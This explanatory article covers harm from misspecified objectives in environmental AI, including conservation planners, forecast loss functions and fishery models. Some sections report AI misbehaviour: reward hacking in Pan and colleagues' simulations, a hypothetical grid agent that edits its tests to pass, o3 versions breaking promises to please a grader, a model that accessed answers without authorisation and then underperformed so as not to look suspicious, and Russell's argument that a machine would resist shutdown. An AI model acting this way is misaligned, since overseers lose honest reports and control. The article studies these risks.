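# Harms from misspecified objectives in AI systems used for environmental management

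## What an objective is in an environmental AI system, and how it can be wrong

Environmental agencies, conservation groups and weather services use artificial intelligence (AI) to count wildlife, forecast the weather, choose land to protect or restore, and suggest how many fish a fleet may catch. Developers build each of these systems to score well on an objective, a stated quantity that the system makes as large or as small as it can. A planning program whose only objective is to protect as much land as possible will buy the cheapest land, which may not hold the most species. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, gave a program this objective in simulated landscapes. On average, it protected more land than a random choice of sites did, but more species died out. The program worked as designed, but its objective measured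 the area of land protected rather than the survival of species, which is what conservationists want.

Harm of this kind comes from a system's decisions and errors, and is a separate matter from the energy and water that computing uses.

### Four jobs, and where the objective sits

Monitoring systems turn photographs, sound recordings or satellite images into records of what lives where. In the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia, rangers use camera traps, which photograph passing animals, and researchers ran the pictures through an animal-detection model called MegaDetector. According to Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026), the model cut the number of images needing analysis from 925,088 to 172,290 and the processing time from six months to two months. The objective of such a model is a loss function, a measure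 of error that training reduces. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains that the usual objective for a program that labels images is to mislabel as few as possible of a fixed set of training pictures. This objective stands in for the real aim of labeling any picture correctly.

Forecasting models have loss functions too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own AI model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025 and moved it to a second version on 12 May 2026. AIFS Single forecasts one value for each place and time, while AIFS ENS uses an ensemble of many runs to forecast a range of outcomes with their probabilities. The two also have different objectives. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) gives the loss function of the 2025 AIFS Single as mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps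 between forecast and outcome, so a miss of four degrees counts sixteen times as much as a miss of one. For the ensemble, ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* shows a loss called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole spread of forecasts with what happened. Neither measure has a term for what a farmer or a reservoir manager will do with the forecast.

In planning, the objective is usually a reward, a score to maximize. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, divided the Atlantic Forest of eastern South America into 16,376 squares and had their software, CAPTAIN, pick 4,800 of them for restoration. Its reward adds up carbon stored, extinction risk reduced and money saved. The system's objective also includes the amount of land to restore, which is not part of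 the reward. The researchers set this amount at about 30% of the squares to mimic a target in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an agreement among 196 countries.

In direct control, the system's choices take effect with no person in between, as with machines that recognise and kill pest animals. The objective of these machines consists of the recogniser's loss function and the agency's list of species to kill. Non-target species are all the animals and plants that the control measure is not meant to affect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated example of direct control, in which a program observes a fish population each year and sets the catch, with the catch as its reward. A real fisheries agency could instead use the same program only for advice.

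### Goals, proxies and malfunctions

The true goal is what the people responsible want from a system, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers use in its place. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels: the ideal specification (everything the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer wrote) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). For the land-buying planner, the ideal specification is the fewest extinctions, the design specification is the most land, and the revealed specification is a collection of cheap plots.

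An objective is misspecified when it ranks some outcomes differently from the true goal, so that a higher score can mean a worse result. Not every proxy has this problem. If more nests always meant more birds, counting nests would correctly rank nature reserves by their number of birds. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses two functions, a true reward and a proxy reward, that each give every outcome a number. If these are called T and P, the objective is misspecified when there are two outcomes, a and b, with T(a) > T(b) but P(a) < P(b), because a system that chooses between them by P will choose b. The paper assumes that the true reward is too complex to write out exactly, which is why designers use a proxy.

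A malfunction is a failure to carry out the objective, for example because of a recognition error or a broken sensor. Tabak (2026), in *Which camera-trap images to review?*, tested SpeciesNet, a program that identifies animals in camera-trap pictures, on four surveys that people had already labelled in full. It missed Canada lynx and the nyala, an African antelope. Tabak also compared estimates of occupancy, the share of sites where a species is present. The program's average error was 0.06 to 0.12 where it had been trained on the local animals and 0.24 in Malawi. The pattern fits distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in.

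A missed lynx can also involve a wrong objective. Suppose a loss function counts every mislabelled picture equally, and a survey holds 10,000 pictures of deer and 10 of lynx. A program that labels every deer correctly but every lynx as a bobcat makes 10 errors. One that finds every lynx but mislabels 100 deer makes 100 errors, so it scores ten times worse even though it is far more useful to someone looking for lynx. Each mislabelled lynx is a malfunction, but the loss function is misspecified because it ranks the first program higher. Tabak's results support the same conclusion, since occupancy estimates depend on whether a species appeared at a site in a given week, and once one picture confirms this, the next fifty add nothing. More training pictures of lynx might fix the malfunction, but fixing the loss function requires changing what counts as an error. Similarly, better engineering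 would only have led the land-buying planner to buy more cheap land.

### Three ways to get an objective wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the faulty objectives in its experiments into three kinds: wrong relative weights on different aims, a wrong measure of the right aim, and too narrow a scope.

The restoration planner shows how much weights can matter. Its reward is

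R = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × budget,

where the designers choose the three weights. Silvestro and colleagues fixed the budget weight at 0.5, divided the other 0.5 between carbon and biodiversity in five different ways, and ran each version on 100 simulated environments of 500 species. With nothing on biodiversity, stored carbon rose by 24% and about 30% of species ended at lower risk of extinction. Under the four versions that gave biodiversity any weight, even 0.1, the share of species was 71% to 76%. Putting the whole 0.5 on biodiversity brought the carbon gain down to about 11%. So for the species in these simulations nearly all the damage came from leaving biodiversity out, and the exact weight mattered much less. Real forests may be less forgiving, since the simulation assumes that restoration removes human disturbance from a square at once.

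Area is probably the most common wrong measure in conservation. Governments agreed under the United Nations biodiversity convention to protect 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020, and the same target called for reserves to be well managed, well connected and representative. Barnes, Glew and colleagues, in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, argue that countries concentrated on the percentages, which are easy to measure and compare, and that this rewards large reserves in places nobody else wants. They compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds without checking whether it has trained staff or whether patients survive. Markets can have the same flaw. Silvestro and colleagues note that one biodiversity credit in Colombia represents one hectare, regardless of how many species benefit.

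An objective has the wrong scope when it covers only part of the space, time or species that people care about. A logging plan scored only on damage in one district can push logging into the next, and a catch limit scored over five years can leave the fishery depleted in the sixth. In the 2022 simulations, Silvestro and colleagues also tried a reward that valued each species at its commercial worth, such as its timber price. It cut species losses by an average of 10.9% compared with random choice, while a reward that counted every species equally cut them by 26%. Results under the commercial reward varied so much that its losses were not statistically distinguishable from those of random choice. This could equally be called a case of wrong weights, since the reward gives little weight to species with low prices and none to those without a price. The categories overlap, so they are more useful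 as a checklist than as a strict classification.

### Goodhart's law

A measure can track a goal well for years and stop doing so once people start to aim at it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives the familiar wording of this principle, known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be ..." Part of the reason is that any proxy leaves things out. Someone choosing among options has to rank them on a single scale, with limited time and money, and whatever the scale omits has no effect on the choice. People under pressure to raise the number then raise it in the easiest way, which may be the way that helps the goal least.

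People can also distort the measure itself. *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (Newton, 2011) warns that this could happen to the Red List Index, which tracks the extinction risk of groups of species. If the index became a target, it could influence which species receive help and how assessors do the underlying assessments. A computer program can find options that score well for the wrong reason just by searching through enough of them, without any motive to distort the measure. Braganza does not conclude that societies should give up proxies, since often they cannot, and neither can designers who need a number to train on.

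### Reinforcement learning

The planner and the fishery program both use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues describe it as a loop between an agent (the program that makes the choices) and an environment (the simulated fishery or forest). At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as the amount of fish in the water, and takes an action, such as a catch of 80 tonnes. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Over thousands or millions of steps, training adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more reward.

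What the agent maximises is the total over the whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on, while γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Because chance affects what happens, the system is trained to maximize the average of this sum over many runs. With γ = 0.95 and yearly steps, 100 tonnes of fish caught in twenty years count as much as about 36 tonnes caught today. The designer chooses γ, so it is part of the objective, like the reward, and can be wrong in the same ways.

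### A simple fish stock

Fisheries give the clearest arithmetic. The stock is the amount of fish, in number or weight, in a managed population. In the simplest model a stock of X tonnes grows in a year by

rX(1 − X/K),

where K is the largest stock the water can support and r is the yearly growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. A small stock grows slowly because it has few breeders, and a stock close to K grows slowly because it is crowded. The slope of the growth curve is r(1 − 2X/K), which is zero at X = K/2. Growth peaks there, at rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a fleet can take every year without shrinking the stock.

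If K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, the best stock is 500 tonnes, which grows by 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year. At 250 or 750 tonnes, the stock grows by only 75 tonnes a year.

Leaving discounting aside, the best way to harvest such a stock is to hold the escapement (the fish left in the water after the harvest) at 500 tonnes. The fleet catches whatever is above that level and nothing when the stock is below it. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues use this rule as the benchmark for their program. A fixed catch of 100 tonnes a year is much riskier, even though it looks equivalent. If a bad winter cuts the stock to 400 tonnes, growth falls to 96 tonnes a year, the fleet still takes 100, and the stock shrinks faster each year until it collapses.

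Discounting changes the optimal escapement. Leaving an extra tonne in the water reduces today's catch by a tonne and returns that tonne next year plus whatever growth it adds, all multiplied by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.95, the loss and the discounted gain balance at an escapement of about 434 tonnes, which yields 98 tonnes a year. With the same biology but γ below about 0.71, the optimal policy is to catch every fish at once, assuming that fishing costs nothing and prices stay constant.

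### Three views of the danger

Researchers disagree about how much misspecified objectives matter in practice. One view is that a wrong objective grows more dangerous as systems grow more capable, because a stronger optimiser is better at finding ways to score highly while harming the true goal, as Pan and colleagues observed in several simulations. Another is that trained systems can manage resources better than people do now. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues support this hope with the example of the declining Argentine hake, for which their program would have set quotas below the actual catches in most years. A third view is that the main question is who chooses the objective, since its weights can express political priorities. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) says this of its own reward.

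The views part on these questions:

- Does a system that pursues a proxy do worse than having no plan, or worse than the managers it would replace?
- Does a more accurate forecast lead to better management?
- Do AI weather models miss extreme events because of their loss functions?
- Does a map of where trees could grow show where people should restore land?
- How much harm comes from recognition errors, rather than wrong objectives, when machines count or kill animals?
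- Can tests, human overseers or the law catch a wrong objective in time?

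## The view that a wrong objective makes a capable system dangerous to nature

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known holder of this view. In one of his examples, people ask a very capable AI system to reverse the acidification of the oceans, which happens as seawater absorbs carbon dioxide from the air. The system invents a catalyst for a rapid reaction between ocean and atmosphere. The water's acidity returns to normal, but "a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere is used up in the process" and people slowly suffocate (Russell, quoted by Danny Fortson in The Times of London).

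Losing a quarter of the oxygen would make air at sea level about as hard to breathe as the air in Bogotá, where millions of people live, so the figure is too small for the effect Russell describes. A larger loss would have that effect, and his point does not depend on the number. The system did what people asked, and nobody told it to leave the oxygen alone because nobody imagined that a request about seawater could involve it.

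Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only k of the n variables it affects "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If lowering an ignored variable raises the score even slightly, the system gains by continuing to lower it, because the objective contains no penalty for doing so. For example, a program that allocates a river's water and is scored only on crops will take the last litre if that increases the harvest at all.

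Adding rules afterwards may not help much. Wells reports another of Russell's examples in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* People tell a climate-control system to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and the easiest way to do that is to get rid of all the people. If the designers forbid killing, the system could reach the same result more slowly by persuading people to have fewer children.

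Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a machine able to invent such a catalyst may correctly predict that people will suffocate, but that the prediction will affect its choice only if its objective gives suffocation some weight. He is answering the objection that such a machine would surely know that people breathe oxygen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a similar argument, that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing.

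### A theorem about limited resources

Whether a system pushes the variables that its objective leaves out to extremes depends on the world the system works in. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out the conditions in a mathematical model of a person with preferences and a robot that takes all the actions.

1. The world has L attributes that people value, and more of each is better. A function U gives the total value of any state of the world.
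2. Resources are limited, so only some states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the room that is left. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.
3. The person gives the robot a proxy objective that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.
4. The robot changes the world bit by bit, pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value, and never stops.

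If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, since life there might be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which true value falls below any chosen level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (that is, for every value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is closed and bounded). Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove, conversely, that if the condition on states fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can push as far as it will go while true value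 keeps returning to a decent level.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As people get more wheat, they gain less from another tonne, and they would give up more of other things to keep the last of their fish.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose a river valley has 100 units of water to divide between irrigation and the river itself. Each doubling of either amount adds one point of true value and each halving subtracts one, so true value is log₂(irrigation) + log₂(river). The program's objective counts only irrigation.

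| Water for irrigation | Water left in the river | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 11.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 10.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The program starts at the top row and moves down. At first it helps the valley, because the fields are dry and the river is full, so a manager who judged it by its first results would be pleased. Past the halfway point it does harm, but its own score keeps rising. After the last row, each further tenfold cut in the river's flow subtracts another 3.3 points, without limit.

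If a law sets a floor of 20 units in the river, the program has to stop at 10.6 points, which is better than where it started, even though its objective is as wrong as before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up make the robot useful. In one, the robot must leave every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, so any gain on the proxy is a true gain. Under this rule, the program in the valley could mend leaking canals but could not take more water from the river. But this requires knowing what to leave alone, and the list is long, partly unknown, and would have had to include oxygen.

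Another remedy is for the person to inspect the world regularly and revise the proxy or switch the robot off. Inspections alone don't guarantee improvement, since a robot could wreck an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain before the first one. They do if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the inspections, and always works on what people currently value most per unit of resources. In the valley's starting state, an extra unit of water is worth nine times as much on the fields as in the river, so irrigation is a good objective for now. At 50 units each, the two are worth the same, and the person should stop the robot. With both remedies together, and some assumptions about the shape of U and the resource limits, the process reaches the best possible state.

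### When extinction scores highest

An objective can also endanger a species even when nobody has overlooked anything. A standard objective in resource economics is to maximize what the owner of a resource, such as a fish stock, earns over time, with later income counting for less. For some animals, the best way to meet this objective is to kill the whole population.

The stock model from the previous section, with its growth rate r and largest possible stock K, shows why. When the stock is X tonnes, an extra tonne left in the water adds r(1 − 2X/K) tonnes of growth a year. If the owner catches that tonne and invests the money, it earns interest at a yearly rate d. Ignoring the cost of fishing, the owner should fish the stock down to the point where the two returns are equal:

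r(1 − 2X/K) = d, which gives X = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

In the earlier example, r was 0.4, and only a very impatient owner would have caught all the fish. For a slow-breeding animal, suppose r = 0.05, K = 1,000 tonnes and the present stock is 500 tonnes, which can yield 12.5 tonnes a year forever. With d = 0.03, the formula gives an optimal stock of 200 tonnes, or 20% of K. Holding the stock at 500 tonnes is worth 12.5/0.03, or about 417 tonnes today. Fishing it down to 200 brings in 300 tonnes at once and 8 tonnes a year afterwards, worth about 567 tonnes in total. Catching everything immediately is worth 500 tonnes, which is less than fishing down to 200 but more than holding the stock at 500.

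If the discount rate d rises to 0.06, an ordinary return for a commercial investor, the 12.5 tonnes a year are worth only 208 tonnes today, while emptying the sea is still worth 500. Whenever d is at least as large as the stock's growth rate r, the most profitable choice is to leave no stock at all.

The mathematician Colin Clark published this result in 1973. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on open access, where each boat races to catch fish before the others do. Clark showed that even a sole owner would exterminate the stock if the discount rate is high enough compared with the population's maximum growth rate and the last animals still sell for more than it costs to catch them. The formula above always meets the second condition because it sets the cost of fishing at zero. In real fisheries, each fish often costs more to find as the stock shrinks, which can protect the remaining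 fish. This protection is weaker when rarity drives up the price, or when boats catch the animal while fishing for something else.

Clark's argument does not depend on AI, but it supports this view because skill makes the outcome worse. A perfect optimiser with the owner's objective would leave no fish, while a less competent manager with the same objective might leave many by mistake. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the survival of the species is an attribute missing from the objective, and its lowest possible value is extinction.

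### Experiments with more capable agents

The theorems describe perfect optimisers. In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested real optimisers of differing capability. They built nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy and scored it on the true reward. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations.

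More capable agents generally did better on the proxy, but in five of the nine cases they did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly because agents beyond a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic case, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks drove a car down a slip road and merged, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. The many cars on the main road never had to brake, so average speed rose, but the stranded passengers made the average commute longer. In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand would have found nothing alarming.

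Whether the true reward fell depended on the kind of error. It fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong measure, and the only case with too narrow a scope. Nine cases are few, but they fit the results from the restoration planner CAPTAIN, where the exact weight on biodiversity mattered much less than whether biodiversity was included at all. None of the settings was an ecosystem, and the networks were tiny by current standards. For anyone managing a forest or a fishery, the sudden shifts are probably the most worrying finding, because a trial with a weaker version of a system would not reveal them.

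Newer work on language models has found a related problem, in which the system tries to satisfy the grader, the automated process that assigns rewards during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

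A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests made it more than twice as responsive to its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

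These results bear on Brooks's objection because some of the models broke the promise even though their written reasoning included the conflict, as Russell would predict. They also suggest that a carefully worded objective may not be enough. If an agency told such a model to restore a wetland and scored it on satellite images of green cover, the model might work out what the images can show and produce that instead of restoring the wetland. But the evidence comes from models without the safety training that normally precedes release, and the tendency rose on only some of the coding and alignment tasks. The evidence also does not apply to small planners like CAPTAIN, which have no representation of a grader.

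### How much a safe objective would have to contain

The obvious response is to write a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculate how much better it would have to be. They consider objectives that score outcomes, rather than ones that score actions directly, such as imitating what a person did.

Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now has fewer small cuts but a serious risk of a catastrophic one. A designer who saw these tricks could forbid both, but there are far too many possible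 tricks to list in advance.

To define a catastrophe, the researchers compare the agent with one that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A catastrophe is a result that falls below a safety threshold set no higher than this. They then prove a lower limit on the information about people's wishes, in bits, that a safe objective must contain:

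information ≥ (1/p) × D.

The term p is the probability that a capable agent can bring about the particular outcome that is easiest to reach. D is larger when an agent pursuing a random objective would do very badly by human standards. The idea behind the formula is that describing one good future takes a lot of information, and any one future is probably out of reach, so the designer also has to describe roughly 1/p fallbacks. For the coding agent, the researchers suggest that one future would take terabytes to describe, and that the designer would have to describe perhaps millions or billions of them.

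That number depends on a strong assumption. In the basic theorem, the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so learning that people like one river full of salmon reveals nothing about the next river. An extended version groups similar outcomes together but still treats the groups as unrelated. What people want from nature is much more regular than this, so the true requirement could be far smaller. The comparison with an agent that knows nothing also fits some environmental systems badly, because a program that opened a dam's gates at random could flood a valley without any competence.

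The same researchers prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. A system whose objective contains very little information can still do better than the know-nothing agent if it optimises that objective only gently. Developers can do this by stopping training early or keeping the system's policy close to one they already trust. They could, for example, let a restoration planner change only part of a map that ecologists have drawn. However, a system held close to existing practice cannot improve on it very much.

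### From advice to control

All these arguments apply only to a system with real power over its surroundings. In *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change*, the ecologist Matthias Rillig (2026) describes how AI might acquire such power over ecosystems. Until now, every cause of global environmental change, from farming to plastic waste, has resulted from human decisions. AI agents, in Rillig's sense, are programs that observe their surroundings, plan, and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. People still design and deploy them, but the decisions that affect an ecosystem are then several steps away from any person, which Rillig calls artificial agency.

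Rillig expects AI agents to take direct control first where people already manage ecosystems tightly, such as on farms, in plantations and in cities. On a future farm, agents could run weeding robots and manage irrigation, fertiliser and pesticides to maximise profit, giving less weight to soil health and pollinators. In a city, they could decide which invasive plants to remove and start with those whose pollen causes allergies. He thinks the handover will be gradual, with software advising land managers at first and people intervening less and less often.

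Indirect effects could reach every ecosystem, and Rillig thinks they are very likely to be more widespread than direct ones. Agents that manage traffic might reduce exhaust gases and particles from tyre wear. Agents that choose ingredients for consumer products might favour a chemical that customers like but that builds up in soil and water for decades. Neither task includes managing nature. Rillig mainly expects changes in the strength, timing and combination of existing kinds of environmental damage, rather than new kinds. He also thinks that well-trained agents could look after ecosystems better than people do now, and he proposes safeguards such as audits of the agents' decisions.

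His article is a forecast, with no measurements and no example of an ecosystem that an AI agent runs today. Still, the farm is similar to the river valley above, except that the objective is profit instead of irrigation and the soil is at risk instead of the river. The results from CAPTAIN and from Pan and colleagues suggest that the amount of harm may depend on whether soil and pollinators get a small weight or none.

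### How far the assumptions hold today

The strongest conclusions depend on the assumption that a system optimises without limit, has wide powers and is not corrected. The AI systems now used in environmental management mostly do not meet these conditions, though some come closer than others.

CAPTAIN picks a set number of forest squares from a list and then stops, so it cannot go on to use up the atmosphere's oxygen. Its developers, like most, train a policy in a simulator for a limited time and then freeze it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their result covers frozen systems, since these no longer explicitly optimise anything. Holders of the view can answer that ordinary harm does not require optimisation to be taken to its limit. The planner that bought cheap land did damage by choosing among the plots on offer, and in the valley the damage begins when only half the water is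 gone.

Most environmental systems only produce counts, maps, forecasts or advice. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) accepts fixed objectives where people can completely and correctly state what they want within the machine's scope of action. Sorting empty camera-trap pictures from the rest comes fairly close to meeting this condition. But a system with a narrow range of outputs can still have wide effects. Setting a catch limit produces a single number, yet it does not meet the condition because that number also affects the seabirds and larger fish that feed on the stock.

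In the 2019 interview with Fortson, Russell agreed that narrow tools of the time "couldn't plan [their] way out of a paper bag", but argued that they are connected to general-purpose AI because advances in one contribute to the other. Developers have since built general-purpose models that act as agents, so more of his argument now applies to existing software, although not yet to the software that manages ecosystems.

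Current systems look safest on correction, since an agency can reset a catch limit every year and throw out a bad map. Russell's best-known reply is that a superintelligent machine would foresee the off switch and guard against it, because it cannot meet its objective once it is off. No fishery program is close to doing this. His other reply, that people often leave harmful systems running, fits the present better. As Rob Wiblin points out in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a company may keep a recommendation algorithm that is bad for society because it makes money. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis's comparison between uncontrollable AI and fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. The comparison shows that a bad objective can survive for decades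 in plain sight, but those companies did their damage without AI, which suggests that machine capability is only part of the problem.

The argument also has some support in nature that it lacks in other fields. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee improvement only if the world changes slowly compared with the time people take to react, but ecological damage can be fast and its repair very slow. If the owner in Clark's model fished the stock down to 200 tonnes and then stopped fishing, the stock would take about 28 years to get back to 500 tonnes. If a species had gone extinct, correcting the objective would not bring it back.

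Overseers also need honest information. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A fisheries agency that relied on a system like this for its stock estimates might not learn that anything was wrong until catches collapsed.

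Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave, instead of giving them fixed objectives. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no reason to resist being switched off, and it tends to leave alone anything whose value it does not know. If its method for de-acidifying the oceans would use up oxygen in the atmosphere, it would ask people before going ahead.

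Russell's scheme is difficult to apply to ecosystems because people disagree about what a forest is for, and he lists how to combine conflicting preferences as an unsolved question. Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what people want, since a shopper who buys the cheapest fish may still want the stock to survive. Only human preferences count in his scheme, so a beetle that nobody cares about would have no protection.

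## The view that trained systems can manage resources better than people do now

People set poor objectives for fisheries and forests long before anyone trained a program to manage them. Given that record, supporters of trained systems argue that a program with an imperfect objective may still do better than the managers it would advise or replace. Much of the evidence comes from Carl Boettiger and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who train programs on simulated fisheries and compare them with the rules that agencies use.

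### The collapse of the northern cod

Northern cod live off Newfoundland and Labrador and once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign fleets took most of that year's catch. The stock then shrank. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles and cut the foreign share.

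*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991) describes what happened next from inside the fisheries department. Managers had adopted a target called F0.1, the fishing rate at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much catch as it would in a barely fished stock. For northern cod, this meant taking about a sixth of the catchable fish each year. To rebuild the stock, they fished at 80% of that rate until 1983, when they believed the spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) had reached their goal of 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes.

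The target was fairly cautious, but the stock estimates were much too high. Scientists had two measures of abundance, the catch rates of commercial boats and the results of research surveys. Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. The surveys always indicated a smaller stock, and the assessors usually took the midpoint, with no particular reason for weighting the two equally. Then the 1986 survey found far more cod than earlier ones. The low results of 1984 and 1985 came from unusually cold water, so the assessors could easily believe that those surveys had missed fish and that the new one was right. The 1987 assessment put the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. Later work cut that assessment's estimate for 1986 to about 60% of its original value.

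Scientists knew about the error by early 1989. The F0.1 target now implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for the year, but the official limit was 235,000 tonnes, which was supposed to hold the stock at its current size. Owens reports in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* that Canada closed the fishery in 1992, which put 30,000 people out of work. The spawning stock kept falling until 1995.

The decline in cod had other causes besides fishing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada also blames extreme cold, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. The department estimates that the natural death rate of older cod rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 between 1992 and 1994. Natural causes alone kill about a third of the fish in a year at a rate of 0.4, and about 92% at 2.5.

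The commercial fishery reopened in 2024. The department estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, up from 284,000 in 2022, and gives a 70% probability that it is in the "healthy zone". Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* objects that the label reflects changed benchmarks more than additional fish. The department partly agrees, and warns in its own report that falling benchmarks have made the stock's status improve faster than its weight. The healthy zone now begins at about 475,000 tonnes, which is 40% of the low end of the range managers aimed for in 1977. That is a large drop, although estimates made decades apart with different models are only roughly comparable.

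### Why single targets fail

Northern cod fits a pattern that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters described the year after the closure in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), using other cases such as the California sardine and the Peruvian anchoveta. They claim that people almost always overexploit resources, often until the resources collapse, because wealth buys political influence, nobody can run controlled experiments on an ocean, and natural ups and downs hide the damage until it is severe. They also describe a ratchet effect, in which a run of good years encourages owners to buy more boats and governments subsidise those boats to save jobs when normal years return, so fishing rarely falls back to its earlier level.

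They criticize maximum sustainable yield because nobody can measure it in time. Scientists find the peak of the growth curve only by fishing the stock past it.

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, criticise any attempt to hold nature steady. When managers suppress natural variation in an ecosystem, the ecosystem loses some of its ability to recover from shocks. Early success makes the problem worse, because agencies then cut research and monitoring to concentrate on efficient control, while industries come to depend on a steady supply.

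Both papers criticize existing management, but neither makes a straightforward case for software. Ludwig and colleagues call it an illusion that technology can solve resource problems, and Holling and Meffe say that more control cannot be the solution. A simulator does offer a way around the measurement problem, since a program can overfish a simulated stock thousands of times without harming any fish. But scientists have to build the simulator from the same records that were too poor to locate the peak.

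### A program that rediscovered a known rule

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues began with a problem that mathematicians had already solved. In 1979 William Reed showed that constant escapement, a rule that aims to leave the same number of fish each year, can remain optimal when a stock's growth varies at random. Next year's stock depends on how many fish are left after the harvest, however many there were before it. So if good and bad years come independently of each other, the best number to leave is the same every year.

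According to *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022), the program observed the size of the stock and could set any quota up to twice the largest stock the water can support. Its only reward was the harvest.

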